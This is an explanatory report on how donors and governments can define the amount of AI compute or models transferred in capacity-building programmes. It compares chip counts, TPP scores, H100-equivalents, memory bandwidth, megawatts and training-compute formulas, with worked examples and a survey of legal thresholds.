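# How to define the compute or model size transferred in AI capacity-building programmes

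## What is transferred, and the units it can be counted in

An AI capacity-building programme, or "transfer programme" for short, gives a country some of what it needs to use or build artificial intelligence, or helps pay for it. The sponsor may be another government, a company or an international body. It may provide specialised chips, time on someone else's computers, finished AI models, or training for officials and engineers. Most of the difficulty in defining what is transferred concerns compute, meaning computing power for AI, whether the recipient owns the chips or uses them as a service.

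Anyone who promises compute has to state an amount, and the recipient will want to check it, but compute is hard to measure. The OECD's 2023 guide for governments, *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, defined AI compute, reviewed the indicators and proxies then in use, and listed obstacles to measuring and comparing what countries have. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), an Oxford white paper, reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen as methods improve, while the compute used to train the most capable models keeps growing exponentially. A fixed amount promised today will therefore provide more ability each year, but it will be a shrinking fraction of what the leading companies use.

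### Three current programmes

In September 2024, the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group, recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". Secretary-General António Guterres followed up in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which offered the General Assembly a Global Fund for AI as an option to consider. Governments and philanthropies would contribute voluntarily, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, and the money would raise a group of the least equipped countries one step on a five-step scale within two to four years. He also proposed a platform where donors could coordinate and a mechanism to match gifts in kind, such as computing credits, with countries that ask for them.

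He also invited member states to set up centres that could join a UN-supported network. Fudan University, which hosts the Chinese member, reports in *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) that the network launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with member institutions from 19 countries and organisations. The network's next tasks include a shared curriculum and wider use of open computing and data infrastructure.

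China has sponsored a separate intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its seat in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement, as Xinhua reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among them. In November, China became the first state to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and was still preparing to become fully operational. China says WAICO will concentrate on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South. One early pledge is counted in people. President Xi Jinping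 promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, as China Economic Review reported in *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

The American scheme is closer to export promotion than to aid. In March 2026 the government invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which run from chips and data storage through models and cybersecurity to finished applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes two kinds of consortium. Standing consortia must cover every layer and keep an offer open to buyers worldwide, while on-demand consortia form around a single deal and supply only the layers it needs. The Department received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026).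 On 16 November it named the first 33 consortia (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). By then the government had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". Applications for on-demand deals were due to open on 30 November.

This is a transfer programme because the government supports the sales with priority access to federal credit, faster review of export licences, and diplomats who present the packages to foreign governments. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the administration could use the programme to approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. If a sale would have gone ahead without the programme, the programme did not transfer the chips in it, and counting them as transferred would be wrong in any unit.

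### A minimum with a price and no quantity

The UN proposal shows most clearly why the amount transferred has to be defined. Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, partly by compute, which he describes as follows:

| Tier | Compute at this tier |
|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Limited computing power, with unreliable connectivity and unstable energy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic infrastructure in universities or government institutions |
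| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-scale resources, such as national data centres or high-performance clusters |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | National platforms and access to advanced cloud systems |
| 4, "AI developers" | Significant domestic capacity, enough to develop large general-purpose models |

The United Nations report describes amounts of compute only as "basic", "mid-scale" and "significant", and gives no figure in any unit, whether chips, hours, operations or model size. To leave tier 0, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity, which he defines as a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, together with a national strategy and international collaboration. This definition is circular on compute. For the routes between tiers, Guterres refers to a companion paper on strategic pathways, one of five reference documents that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies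 lists among its *Publications*.

The omission is a little surprising, because he expects the minimum to be similar in scale across countries, at least in the early stages. If so, a single figure could serve nearly every country. The purposes he gives also narrow the range, since a tier 0 country is to pilot uses of AI in its public services and reuse existing models, which takes far less compute than training a new one from scratch.

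Price is probably not a good measure of how much is transferred. Guterres expects the fund to start mainly with least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. There are 92 of these, and he does not say how many the first group would include. Spread evenly over all 92, $1 billion to $3 billion comes to roughly $11 million to $33 million each, which has to cover skills, data and institutions as well as machines. He also lists larger commitments expressed in money, including a $60 billion fund for Africa and 200 billion euros of European investment, but notes that several such announcements identified no clear source of funds. Even where the money arrives, the compute it buys depends on the year, the supplier and the local price of electricity.

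The gap would matter once a payment depended on it. One of his options is debt forgiveness, in which a creditor cancels a country's debt in return for investment in AI capacity. The milestones he suggests for such a deal are setting up "minimum compute infrastructure" or training specified numbers of AI professionals. An auditor could check the number of professionals trained, but the creditor and debtor would have only their own opinions on whether the infrastructure met the minimum.

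### Floors and ceilings

A number in a transfer agreement can be a floor or a ceiling. A floor is the least a recipient is to receive, and the Global Fund would need one. Export controls use ceilings, which limit how much a recipient may receive. Under the agreement announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the Department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 "advanced chips" through 2028. Up to 100,000 of these may go to Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 to data centres that US companies operate in the country. These limits don't establish how many chips Qatar will get, and since the announcement names no chip model, they don't establish how much computing the chips could do either.

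A poor unit causes opposite problems under a floor and a ceiling. If the agreed measure overstates a shipment, for example by counting each chip at its advertised top speed, a donor bound by a floor can meet its obligation on paper while the recipient gets less usable compute than both sides intended. Under a ceiling, the same measure is merely cautious, because the recipient reaches the limit early. A measure that understates the shipment reverses these risks. Donors under a floor therefore gain from overcounting, while exporters under a ceiling gain from undercounting.

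A government might promise a partner a minimum amount of compute while its own licensing office sets a maximum for the same shipment, and the two figures need not use the same unit. It helps to settle whether a number is a promise or a limit before debating its accuracy.

### Hardware, computing time and models

A sponsor can hand over compute-related capacity in three forms, and they behave differently once delivered.

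Hardware is the most tangible thing a programme can transfer. iAfrica reported that the University of Cape Town is setting up a cluster of AI chips under a £58 million partnership between the British and Canadian governments' development arms. Chips last for years, and their owner can put them to any use. The owner must also house, power, cool and repair them, which will be difficult in a country with an unstable grid.

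When a programme provides computing time, the recipient runs its work over the internet on the sponsor's or a cloud company's chips. Guterres thinks a small amount of local compute combined with cloud services may be the most workable start for countries at tiers 0 and 1, because it needs less money up front. The sponsor is responsible for upkeep but can switch the service off, and the recipient keeps no machine when the agreed hours run out.

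Governments have begun to treat shipped chips and remote access alike in their export controls. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls, issued a rule that brings the restrictions on remote use of advanced chips closer to those on shipping them (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The agency was worried that buyers could get round the shipping rules by renting machines in third countries. A floor that counts only the chips that cross a border would also miss remote access, so a sponsor who provides a lot of it would get no credit.

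A trained model is a file containing a long list of numbers. Copying it costs almost nothing, so a sponsor can give the same model to fifty countries and still have it. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download and run it, and no sponsor can take the copies back. Recipients still need chips to run their copies. Some programmes will instead offer access to a model that the sponsor hosts. The recipient then gets both the use of a model and some computing time, and it is not obvious which to count.

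### Work, speed and size

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. People often write "FLOPS" for both, which would be an expensive mistake in a contract. A supercomputer that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s (a one followed by eighteen zeros) does 10^18 FLOP in one second, so a contract for "10^18 FLOPS" could mean either the whole machine or one second of its use.

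Chips run below their peak speed on real work because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. Cloud providers and research centres often avoid having to account for it by counting GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, regardless of how much computation it does.

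The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Developers report the amount of text they train on in tokens, and companies also measure use in tokens. Stan reported that Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 American consortia, gives every role among its own staff a monthly token budget.

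AI models use compute in two stages, training and inference. In training, computers process a large amount of text and adjust the model's parameters step by step. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, and it rises with the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once, whereas the cost of inference recurs with every request and grows with the number of users. Guterres expects countries leaving tier 0 to mainly reuse existing models. Countries that do so will use most of their compute for inference, with a little extra training to adapt models to local languages or tasks.

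### An example: 1,000 chips for one year

Suppose a donor gives a country the use of 1,000 H100 chips for one year. The H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Assume the chips run day and night and real jobs achieve 35% of that speed.

Each chip then performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.35, or about 3.46 × 10^14, operations per second. A thousand of them perform 3.46 × 10^17. A year of 365 days has 31,536,000 seconds, so the total is:

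1,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Most of these inputs are facts about the chip or the calendar, but the 35% and the assumption that the cluster runs day and night are not. The total is proportional to the percentage, so the same chips deliver about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% and about 1.6 × 10^25 at 50%. If power cuts stop the cluster for a quarter of the year, the total at 35% drops to about 8.2 × 10^24, even though the donor has supplied every chip it promised.

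This gift is small compared with the clusters of the largest AI companies, which hold a hundred thousand chips or more, but it would be large for many recipients. GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* (2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 GPUs are available across Africa for training models on local-language data, a number that the gift in this example would at least double.

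The same gift can be counted as 1,000 chips, 8.76 million GPU-hours (one year of continuous use), or roughly 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It can't be counted in parameters, because the recipient could use the compute to train one large model, to train dozens of small ones, or only to run inference on a model it downloaded for free.

### Four views on what to count

Some people would count chips, adjusted for their speed, because chips are physical objects that an inspector can find. Others would count training computation, which some laws already use to decide which models need scrutiny. A third option is to count the model's parameters, which anyone who has the file can do. A fourth is to measure the access people actually receive and what they manage to do with it.

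The UN's scientific panel on AI gives this last view some support. According to the summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, posted in November 2026, the panel finds that compute, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story", and that whether a country benefits also depends on expertise, relevant data and working institutions. This is a reason to count more things, but it does not provide the compute figure that the Global Fund lacks.

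Most of the people who developed these measures designed them for export control, safety law or official statistics, not for gifts or subsidies, so their arguments will sometimes fail when applied to transfers. For example, if a threshold covers only the world's largest training runs, nothing will meet it in a country that trains no models and wants enough compute to run one.

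## Counting the chips

A donor that promises AI chips can prove delivery with a packing list. The recipient can count the chips by model, and manufacturers publish how fast each model runs. The count stays the same whether the recipient trains a model for local languages, runs a chatbot for farmers or leaves the machines idle for six months, so the donor knows what it owes on the day it signs. By contrast, fulfilling a promise about computation performed or results achieved depends on what the recipient does long after the donor has paid.

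US export officials have worked out this way of counting in the most detail. Under the filing rules in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the US regulations as they stood in August 2026, an exporter scores every chip in an order, adds up the scores and submits the total with a purchase order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then generally limits the licence to the quantity on that order. Although the rules were written to limit exports, a donor could use an invoice and a data sheet to calculate the same total for a gift.

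The scores are necessary because a plain count treats very different chips as equal. The Qatar agreement has this weakness because it refers to 300,000 "advanced chips" without specifying which ones.

### Working out a chip's score

The score is called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defines it in the technical notes to the control-list entry for advanced chips, which it rewrote in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

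AI chips spend most of their time on one kind of step: they multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations. TPP starts with the most multiply-accumulates a chip could theoretically perform in a second, in trillions ("MacTOPS"), doubles that, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

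Data sheets already include the doubling, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length.

The score accounts for bit length because a chip can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Without this correction, a seller could double a chip's score just by quoting the 8-bit speed.

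One trap remains in the data sheet. For the standard H100, which Nvidia calls the SXM version, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, both with a star. A data sheet from Nvidia (2024) explains that the starred figures assume "sparsity" and are half as high without it. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and it only helps if developers have arranged a model's zeros in a particular pattern. TPP leaves it out:

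- At 16 bits: (1,979 ÷ 2) × 16 = 15,832
- At 8 bits: (3,958 ÷ 2) × 8 = 15,832

When the formats give different results, BIS uses the highest. The gift of 1,000 H100s in the earlier example comes to about 15.8 million TPP.

Even "H100" isn't precise enough for a contract. Nvidia also sells an H100 NVL, whose 16-bit speed gives a TPP of 13,368, 16% less than the standard version's. The 2024 data sheet rounds the standard version's speed up to 2,000 trillion operations per second, which would make its TPP 16,000. A precise agreement would name both the version and the data sheet.

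The Qatar figure is much less precise. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold for the main US control. A GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system has a TPP of about 60,000. So 300,000 advanced chips could total anywhere from 1.5 billion to 18 billion TPP.

### The Diffusion Framework

The fullest attempt to allot chips to countries by TPP is BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It left 18 close allies mostly free to buy and kept the strict controls on China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every country in between got the same cap, a combined TPP of 790 million across 2025 to 2027. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) puts this at roughly 50,000 H100s, which is consistent with a TPP of 15,832 per H100. Switzerland and Saudi Arabia had the same cap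 as far smaller and poorer countries, although BIS could double it for a government that gave security assurances.

BIS also created an exception for small orders. Any single owner could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s, without a licence. The 1,000-chip gift would have used 59% of that allowance, and the exporter would have had to ship directly to the owner and notify BIS. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that amounts approved under a licence count against the national cap. The gift would have used 2% of the cap with a licence, but none of it under the exception.

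The allowance applied to each owner of chips rather than to each country. Ten universities in one country could each have received 1,699 H100s in a year without a licence, nearly 17,000 in total. That may be reasonable in a security rule, since ten scattered clusters are less worrying than one large one. A donor with a national target would have to add up the chips at all ten universities.

Other counting rules in the Framework would have odd effects if copied into a promise. The cap applied to a country's installed base, meaning the chips in place there, so a chip stopped counting if it broke, went missing or left the country through resale. Under a cap, this lets the buyer replace the chip, but under a floor it would oblige the donor to replace every chip that failed or that the recipient sold, for as long as the promise ran. Most donors would probably rather count chips once, on arrival,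 though recipients with poor access to repairs have good reason to prefer counting the installed base.

Chips too slow to fall under the control did not count towards the cap. Goujon and colleagues give the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Its TPP is 2,368, so a country could have imported 100,000 of them, with a combined 237 million TPP, and still had its whole cap left. A floor with the same cut-off would give a donor no credit for older or slower chips, even if they were what the recipient needed.

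The country caps also excluded chips belonging to approved data-centre companies. BIS gave these companies separate allocations, which for some of them rose on a schedule. An American cloud company could therefore have run tens of thousands of chips in a country whose official total stayed near zero. Any promise of chips to a country needs a rule on whether to count those that foreign companies own or operate. In Qatar, for example, up to two-thirds of the permitted chips may go to data centres that US companies operate.

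These provisions were never really tested, because in May 2025, just before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Framework and would not enforce it. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, the announcement stopped enforcement but left the rule in the regulations. The Framework is therefore an example of how to write a definition in TPP, but it provides no evidence of how well such a definition works in practice.

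### The 2026 draft and the rule now in force

Commerce's first attempt at a replacement counted in chips. The draft would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, as Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) summarises what Bloomberg and Reuters learned about the steps:

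- For up to 1,000 GB300 GPUs, a fairly simple review, with some exemptions.
- For purchases of up to 100,000 chips, possible assurances between governments.
- For installations near 200,000 chips, possible on-site inspections by US officials.
- For more than 200,000 GB300 GPUs under one owner in one country, a role for the host government in the approval, strict security commitments, and "matching" investment in American AI infrastructure.

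In this summary, Bloomberg's figures are for GB300s, while Reuters' are for unspecified chips. The chip model matters a lot for a rule, because 200,000 GB300 GPUs have the same TPP as about 758,000 H100s. The name "GB300" is also ambiguous, because Nvidia's GB300 "superchip" joins one CPU to two GPUs. An order for 1,000 GB300s might therefore contain 1,000 GPUs or 2,000.

Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, about two weeks after it went out for review. Freifeld reported that an official told Reuters the rule had never been more than a draft.

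Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, formally removes most of the Framework. The law firm says BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over certain foreign-made chips, neither of which allots a quantity of chips to a country. The new rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS cites the risk that buyers will pass chips on.

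The new rule still uses TPP to limit remote access. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. That is 758 H100s or 200 GB300 GPUs. BIS adds together the TPP of data centres that operate as a linked whole. A sponsor that donated 1,000 H100s could run into this limit by accident if the recipient rented out more than about three-quarters of them to Chinese companies.

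### H100-equivalents and number formats

Few ministers will know how much computing power 790 million TPP is, so Goujon and colleagues convert it into H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware with the same stated performance as one H100. "Stated performance" can refer to any of several speeds, so the number of H100-equivalents depends on which speed is used. The table compares an H100 with one GPU in a GB300 system, in trillions of operations per second without sparsity.

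| Number format | H100 | GB300 GPU | H100s per GB300 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | about 1.3 | 0.02 |
| 16-bit | 989.5 | about 2,500 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | about 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit | not supported | about 15,000 | 7.6 (against the H100 at 8 bits) |
| TPP (a score, not a speed) | 15,832 | about 60,000 | 3.8 |

A GB300 GPU is therefore worth between a fiftieth of an H100 and nearly eight H100s, depending on the number format. Scientists use 64-bit numbers for physical simulations such as weather forecasting, and Nvidia gave up most of the GB300's speed in that format to make room for AI work. An exchange rate based only on AI formats would be a poor guide for a national computing centre that runs both weather models and AI.

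A chip's TPP should be the same whichever number format is used, and for the H100's 8-bit and 16-bit speeds it is. But on the GB300, going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers triples the speed instead of doubling it, so the TPP rises from 40,000 to 60,000, and BIS uses the higher figure. Developers mostly use 4-bit numbers to run finished models, while 16-bit numbers remain common in training.

This could substantially reduce the computing power a recipient gets. If the donor in the example replaced its 1,000 H100s with GB300 GPUs of equal total TPP, it would need to send only 264. Those chips would run 16-bit training at two-thirds of the speed of the original gift, yet the donor would still have met the terms of its promise. An agreement in H100-equivalents can avoid this if it specifies the number format, which should be the one the recipient plans to use.

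### Megawatts

Companies often describe data centres by the electrical power they draw. A standard H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them need up to 0.7 megawatts, and the servers, networking and cooling around them can roughly double that. Power is worth stating in any hardware agreement with a country whose grid is weak, so the host knows how much electricity it must supply. Outsiders can also estimate a data centre's power from its substations and cooling equipment without entering the building.

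As the measure of a gift, though, power rewards waste. A promise of 0.7 megawatts of chips could mean any of the following:

| Chips that draw 0.7 megawatts | Combined TPP |
|---|---|
| 1,750 A100s, at 400 watts each | 8.7 million |
| 1,000 H100s, at 700 watts each | 15.8 million |
| 500 GB300 GPUs, at 1,400 watts each | 30 million |

If a programme sets a minimum in megawatts, a donor could meet it by sending its oldest hardware, and the recipient would pay more for electricity per calculation. Counting chips has a similar fault, because an A100 counts the same as a GB300. Total processing performance (TPP) is clearly better than either measure for comparing generations of chips, even though it is biased towards 4-bit arithmetic.

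### What peak speed leaves out

All of these units except power and the plain count are based on a chip's peak arithmetic speed, so they miss differences in memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a data-centre services company, gives the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H200 as 989.5 trillion operations per second and its TPP as 15,832, both the same as the H100's. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and can read from it at 4.8 terabytes per second rather than 3.35.

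For a country that mainly runs existing models, the H100 and H200 are far from identical. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read all of it, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. An H200 takes about 15 milliseconds, which allows up to about 69. The arithmetic units are idle for most of that time, so making them faster would hardly help.

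The gap can widen when there are many users. One pass through the parameters can serve many requests at once, but each conversation also needs its own memory. After loading the model, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for conversations and the H200 has 71, so the H200 can hold about seven times as many. Actual systems hold fewer because they need some memory for other things, but the H200 is still the better chip to donate for a public chatbot, even though a donor whose pledge is measured in TPP gets no extra credit for choosing it.

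The H20 is a more extreme case. Its TPP is only 15% of the H100's, but it reads from memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100. Faster memory also helps with training by making larger models practical to train and letting chips work more efficiently, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group.

TPP also leaves out the links between chips. Training a large model requires hundreds or thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so 1,000 H100s in one well-connected hall can do work that 50 H100s at each of twenty universities cannot, even though the total TPP is the same. Under Commerce's withdrawn draft, buyers who wanted an exemption for a small order would have had to run software that stops the chips from joining into large clusters. A country that received such chips could not have trained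 a large model on them, though their TPP would have been unchanged.

Software is harder to quantify. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, or 1.3 H100s, but much AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which does not run on AMD's chips. AMD has its own equivalent, and popular tools support both, but a small team with older or unusual code might still lose months switching. The included software varies even among Nvidia's products. The H100 NVL comes with a five-year subscription to Nvidia's business software, while buyers of the standard H100 pay extra for it.

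All of these gaps tend to lower utilisation, so a recipient can do less with the chips a donor ships.

### Adding a second figure

Supporters of counting hardware can reasonably answer the memory problem by including memory in the definition. BIS has already done something similar in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows case-by-case review of a sale to China, instead of a likely refusal, only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains this bandwidth as the combined speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory. The H200 is well below both limits, while the MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, is only just below them.

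Applicants must also report the speed of the chip's external links, its memory capacity and its peak power use. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample from each shipment. So exporters of these chips already collect most of the figures needed for a fuller definition of a transfer.

While a ceiling requires a chip to stay under both limits, a floor would require the donor to reach both minimums, which works well in the example. The original 1,000 H100s have 15.8 million TPP and a combined memory bandwidth of 3,350 terabytes per second. The 264 GB300 GPUs that match them on TPP have 8 terabytes per second each, or about 2,110 in total, which is 37% too little. The donor would have to send 419 to reach both figures. Those 419 chips would also be slightly faster than the original 1,000 at 16-bit training, so the bandwidth requirement happens to fix the number-format problem.

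A second figure protects the recipient but gives a donor no credit for exceeding the bandwidth minimum. Someone who sends H200s instead of H100s exceeds that minimum by 43% but still has to send 1,000 chips to meet the TPP minimum. A second figure also makes it harder to say which of two donors has given more if one leads on TPP and the other on bandwidth.

Totals also don't show whether the chips can work together, since twenty small clusters have the same combined bandwidth as one large one. A donor can address this by stating the size of the largest connected cluster and the speed of its links. No comparable figure exists for software, so the agreement would have to name the programs that must run on the machines, and the recipient's engineers should run them before anyone signs for the delivery.

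## Counting the computation used to train a model

A sponsor could promise an amount of computation instead of chips, for example enough to train a model using 10^24 FLOP. Which chips are used would then matter much less to the recipient. If the links between chips are slow or the code runs badly on an unfamiliar chip, training takes longer, and the sponsor has to keep the machines running until it ends. If the sponsor had promised hardware, the recipient would bear the cost of the extra time.

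### The case for a training budget

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using this measure in regulation, where a government needs a quick way to pick out models that might be dangerous. Its argument does not concern transfers, but most of the advantages it lists would also help a sponsor.

An operation is the same on any brand of chip, so a budget of 10^24 FLOP still applies if the supplier changes. This is useful because export rules can change between signing and delivery.

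Training compute also roughly tracks a model's ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Better prediction usually brings better performance on practical tasks. The number of parameters alone is a weaker guide, because a large model trained on little text can do worse than a small one trained on a lot. Training compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Partly for this reason, the European Commission uses it in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's AI Act applies to such models.

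Both sides can work out the training compute before anyone buys a chip. Developers reserve computing well ahead of a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can confirm afterwards how much computing a customer used without learning the customer's secrets. The cost of a run is proportional to its compute, so a finance ministry could convert a FLOP budget into dollars at current prices.

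Drafters would not have to start from nothing either, since the EU and two American states already define the quantity in law.

### Two ways to calculate it

A developer can calculate training compute from the model or from the hardware, and the European Commission accepts either. For many language models, the calculation from the model is a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute in operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Using the parameter takes one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more.

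The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number used per token. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to relate tokens to one another, which becomes significant when a model trains on very long documents.

The calculation from the hardware is the one that gave 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the gift of 1,000 H100s:

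C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation.

Suppose a country wants a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single H100, and has 15 trillion tokens of text to train it on. From the model, the budget is:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

From the hardware, 1,000 H100s that run for 24 days at 35% utilisation give:

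1,000 × (24 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The two results agree because 24 days is the time this budget takes at 35% utilisation.

 A planner would normally run the hardware formula backwards, starting from the budget and solving for the number of days, as this example does.

Utilisation is still a guess at that stage. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples. A sponsor who also assumed 50% would book 17 days instead of 24. If the cluster then reached only 35%, the booking would end with about 30% of the training text unprocessed. It is safer for an agreement to specify the number of operations to be completed than the number of days to be booked.

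The number format can also halve the amount of training a recipient can do. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, whereas TPP adjusts for bit length. An H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a sponsor who assumes 8-bit training could convert the same compute budget into 12 days of chip time. That is fair if the recipient trains at 8 bits, but a team whose code uses 16-bit numbers could process only half its training text.

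The two methods can also give very different results. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware. The model would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total under the other formula, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours included other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate. An agreement should therefore specify the method as well as the number.

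### The figures in law

Five official documents have drawn a line in training compute, and four of them are still current.

| Document | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Guidance, not binding |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
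| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable, and its developer takes on extra safety duties. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change this threshold (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

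The European Commission's 10^23 FLOP figure, by contrast, helps developers judge whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of text takes roughly this much compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that there are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP falls inside it.

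The European Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the figure because several of the smaller models it had looked at came from universities and research non-profits, and it decided that these models were not typical of what the Act should cover. They may be very typical of what a transfer programme should cover. A university that trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens uses only 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so a drafter who borrowed the Commission's marker as a definition of "AI model" would exclude that project.

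California's wording is taken from the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate text is nearly identical. Both states count integer operations as well as floating-point operations. This is sensible wording for a contract, because a developer who trained a model using only integer operations would otherwise be counted as using no FLOP.

When the governor first signed New York's law in December 2025, it also required a compute cost above $100 million and covered models that developers had distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions. Cooley also noted that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) confirms the 2027 start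 date.

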